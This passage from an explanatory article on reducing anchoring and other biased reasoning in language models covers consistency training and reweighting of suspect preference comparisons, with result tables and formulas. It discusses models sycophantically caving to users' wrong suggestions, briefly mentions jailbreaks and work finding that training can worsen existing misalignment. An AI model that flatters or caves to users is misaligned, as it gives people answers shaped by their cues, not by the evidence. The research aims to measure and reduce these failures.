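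### Training the model to give the same answer

Ordinary preference data doesn't show raters how the model would have answered without the anchor. Bias-augmented consistency training supplies that comparison from the model's own answers. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

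1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that a particular option is correct.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved reasoning and answer in response to the cued question.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss for each cued prompt as

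−log π(y given the cued prompt),

where y is the original model's response to the uncued prompt. Averaged over many responses, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities after the cue match the original model's probabilities without it. If the uncued answers haven't changed in the meantime, the log-odds gap between the two prompts is then zero.

The method trains a model to give the same answer with and without an anchor, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it also preserves the model's mistakes. If a model answers 72 when asked Gandhi's age without an anchor, the training would teach it to give the same wrong answer after the slot machine stops on 79.

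Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so the suggestion was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned the opposite bias of avoiding whatever the user suggested. They also trained a control model on its own responses to questions without a suggestion, to measure the effect of further training alone.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a wrong option when each cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it instead shows how often the model changed its answer. The researchers trained the model only on the first cue and tested it on questions from datasets not used in training.

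| Cue | Original model | Control training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square next to an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Fake earlier answer from the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Misleading pattern in examples of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
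| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86 per cent, and the average effect of the other cues fell by 37 per cent, or 16 points. Control training accounts for 5 of those points, leaving 11 for consistency training.

The benefit carried over well to some cues but hardly at all to the order of options. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. The method also can't target order directly, because every version of the question must list its options in some order. The training did not make answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question either. Training with many wordings of the suggestion worked better than training with one, which reduced bias on untrained cues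 by an average of only 20 per cent.

The training also reduced errors that a human rater might miss. Chua and colleagues read answers to MMLU questions and found that GPT-3.5 followed the cue but gave coherent reasoning in 27 per cent of its responses. Consistency training lowered this to 15 per cent. A rater who didn't know the answer could easily have rewarded those responses, particularly since the models almost never mentioned the cue in their reasoning.

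Accuracy on uncued questions did not improve. It was 62.9 per cent in the original model, 61.5 after consistency training and 61.1 after control training. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 per cent, which suggests that the model had become more likely to ignore text it was supposed to use. A real user's suggestion is often evidence about the answer, unlike the random suggestions used in training. Gupta and colleagues had the same problem when they reduced a model's attention to cues, which removed 75 per cent of the added caving but also 76 per cent of the accuracy gained from correct cues.

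Later researchers extended the method from the model's responses to its internal states. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes both versions with one formula, the average of

d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)).

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of changing the prompt x, f is the output or internal state to compare, and d measures the difference. For anchoring, the two prompts could be the Gandhi question with the slot machine stopping on 64 and on 79. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found that training on outputs protected better than training on internal states against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, which also cites evidence that consistency training can worsen a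 model's existing misalignment.

None of these results covers numerical anchors in open estimation questions. The closest evidence is from Huang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on unbiased conversations barely changed the share of anchored questions. The reduction in bias from irrelevant facts is encouraging, but a model that learns to ignore a remark about option B may still be influenced by a number in the prompt when it has to give a numerical answer.

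### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Consistency training does without human judgments altogether. Horter and colleagues keep them, but give less weight to comparisons that look biased. They start from the usual formula for preferences, with an added rationality parameter c:

P(A over B) = σ(c × (r(A) − r(B))).

If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, people should choose A 88 per cent of the time when c is 1, but only 55 per cent of the time when c is 0.1. A choice at 0.1 is almost random, so it provides little evidence about which answer is better. When the reward model starts with equal scores for A and B, a comparison with c at 0.1 pushes the scores apart a tenth as strongly as one with c at 1.

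Standard training uses the same c for every comparison. Lowering it for all of them can't remove a bias, because the reward model can compensate by spreading its scores further apart. Horter and colleagues therefore set c separately for each comparison:

c = σ(k × (θ − q)),

where q is the estimated probability that bias influenced the choice, θ is the threshold at which c falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a comparison with q at 0.2 gets a c of 0.95, and one with q at 0.8 gets 0.05.

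Another language model estimates q. In the main experiment, Mistral 7B Instruct received the prompt and both answers, in each order to offset its own position bias, and classified one answer as more biased. The estimate applies to the answer the person chose rather than to the question, so a person who resists a tempting wrong answer keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues ran their experiment without human raters. They took questions from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, paired the least biased option with the most biased one, and labeled the biased option as preferred in most comparisons. They trained reward models on these labels and used the reward models to tune Mistral 7B by reinforcement learning. They then measured how often it chose the unbiased option, which was 42.4 per cent of the time before tuning.

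| Biased labels for each unbiased label | Fixed c | Adjusted c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When c was fixed and three quarters of the labels favored the biased option, reinforcement learning amplified that preference until the model almost never chose the unbiased one. Other fixed values of c and random values did no better, so the gain came from lowering c for the right comparisons.

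The evidence on anchoring alone is weaker. Horter and colleagues trained a model on a separate set of 205 questions about eight biases, then tested it on 100 anchoring questions from the larger set. It chose the unbiased answer 44.3 per cent of the time, up from 37.7 per cent for the untuned model. The correct answers were split evenly between the labels A and B, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

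These results are all improvements in accuracy on prompts designed to cause a bias. Without control prompts, they don't show how much the shift changed. A model could score well by learning to choose whichever option lay further from the anchor, even if that moved it past its control answer. Kraishan's results show such a reversal with a different bias, framing, where all seven models moved in the opposite direction from people.

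The reward calculations also suggest a limit to what better weighting can do. In the idealized case, a reward model with no anchoring bias leaves the starting model's log-odds gap unchanged. Removing biased comparisons could therefore stop human feedback from adding to the anchoring, but it wouldn't necessarily remove what was there before. The artificial labels may have reduced this existing anchoring as well, because they gave the reward model many examples in which the anchored answer was worse. Comparisons from real raters would include fewer such examples.

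### When the estimator shares the bias

The method depends on a judge that can recognize biases the raters missed. Suppose three comparisons favor the biased answer and one favors the unbiased answer, and c is always either 0.95 or 0.05.

| Estimator | Weight for the biased answer | Weight for the unbiased answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the bias | 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Shares the raters' bias | 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 | 0.05 |

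A good estimator turns a 3-to-1 majority for the biased answer into a majority of about 6 to 1 against it, but an estimator that shares the raters' bias increases the original majority to 57 to 1.

Horter and colleagues found that the gains depended heavily on how well the judge identified each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points on all 21 biases that the judge identified at least 85 per cent of the time, and by at most 1 point on the four where it did little better than chance. They note that these poor judgments did no further harm, but accuracy with a fixed c was already below 2 per cent on average, so it had almost no room to fall.

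They also added random noise to the judge's estimates until the judge was right only 57 per cent of the time, and calculated that the adjusted weights would still do more good than harm. Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a bias that the judge shares with the raters skews the comparisons in the same direction.

To guard against this in the main experiment, the researchers checked the judge on 20 labeled examples for each type of bias and reversed its verdicts if it was usually wrong. This check requires knowing the unbiased answers and which bias to look for, and a developer working with ordinary preference data may know neither.

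Such a failure is likely with anchoring, because the judge reads the same anchor as the rater. A later version of Mistral 7B Instruct anchored on about half of the SynAnchors questions. It might be safer to have people compare the same two answers with and without the anchor in the prompt, and to lower the weight when their preference changes. This would measure the anchor's influence without relying on a model to recognize it, but would require at least two judgments for every comparison.
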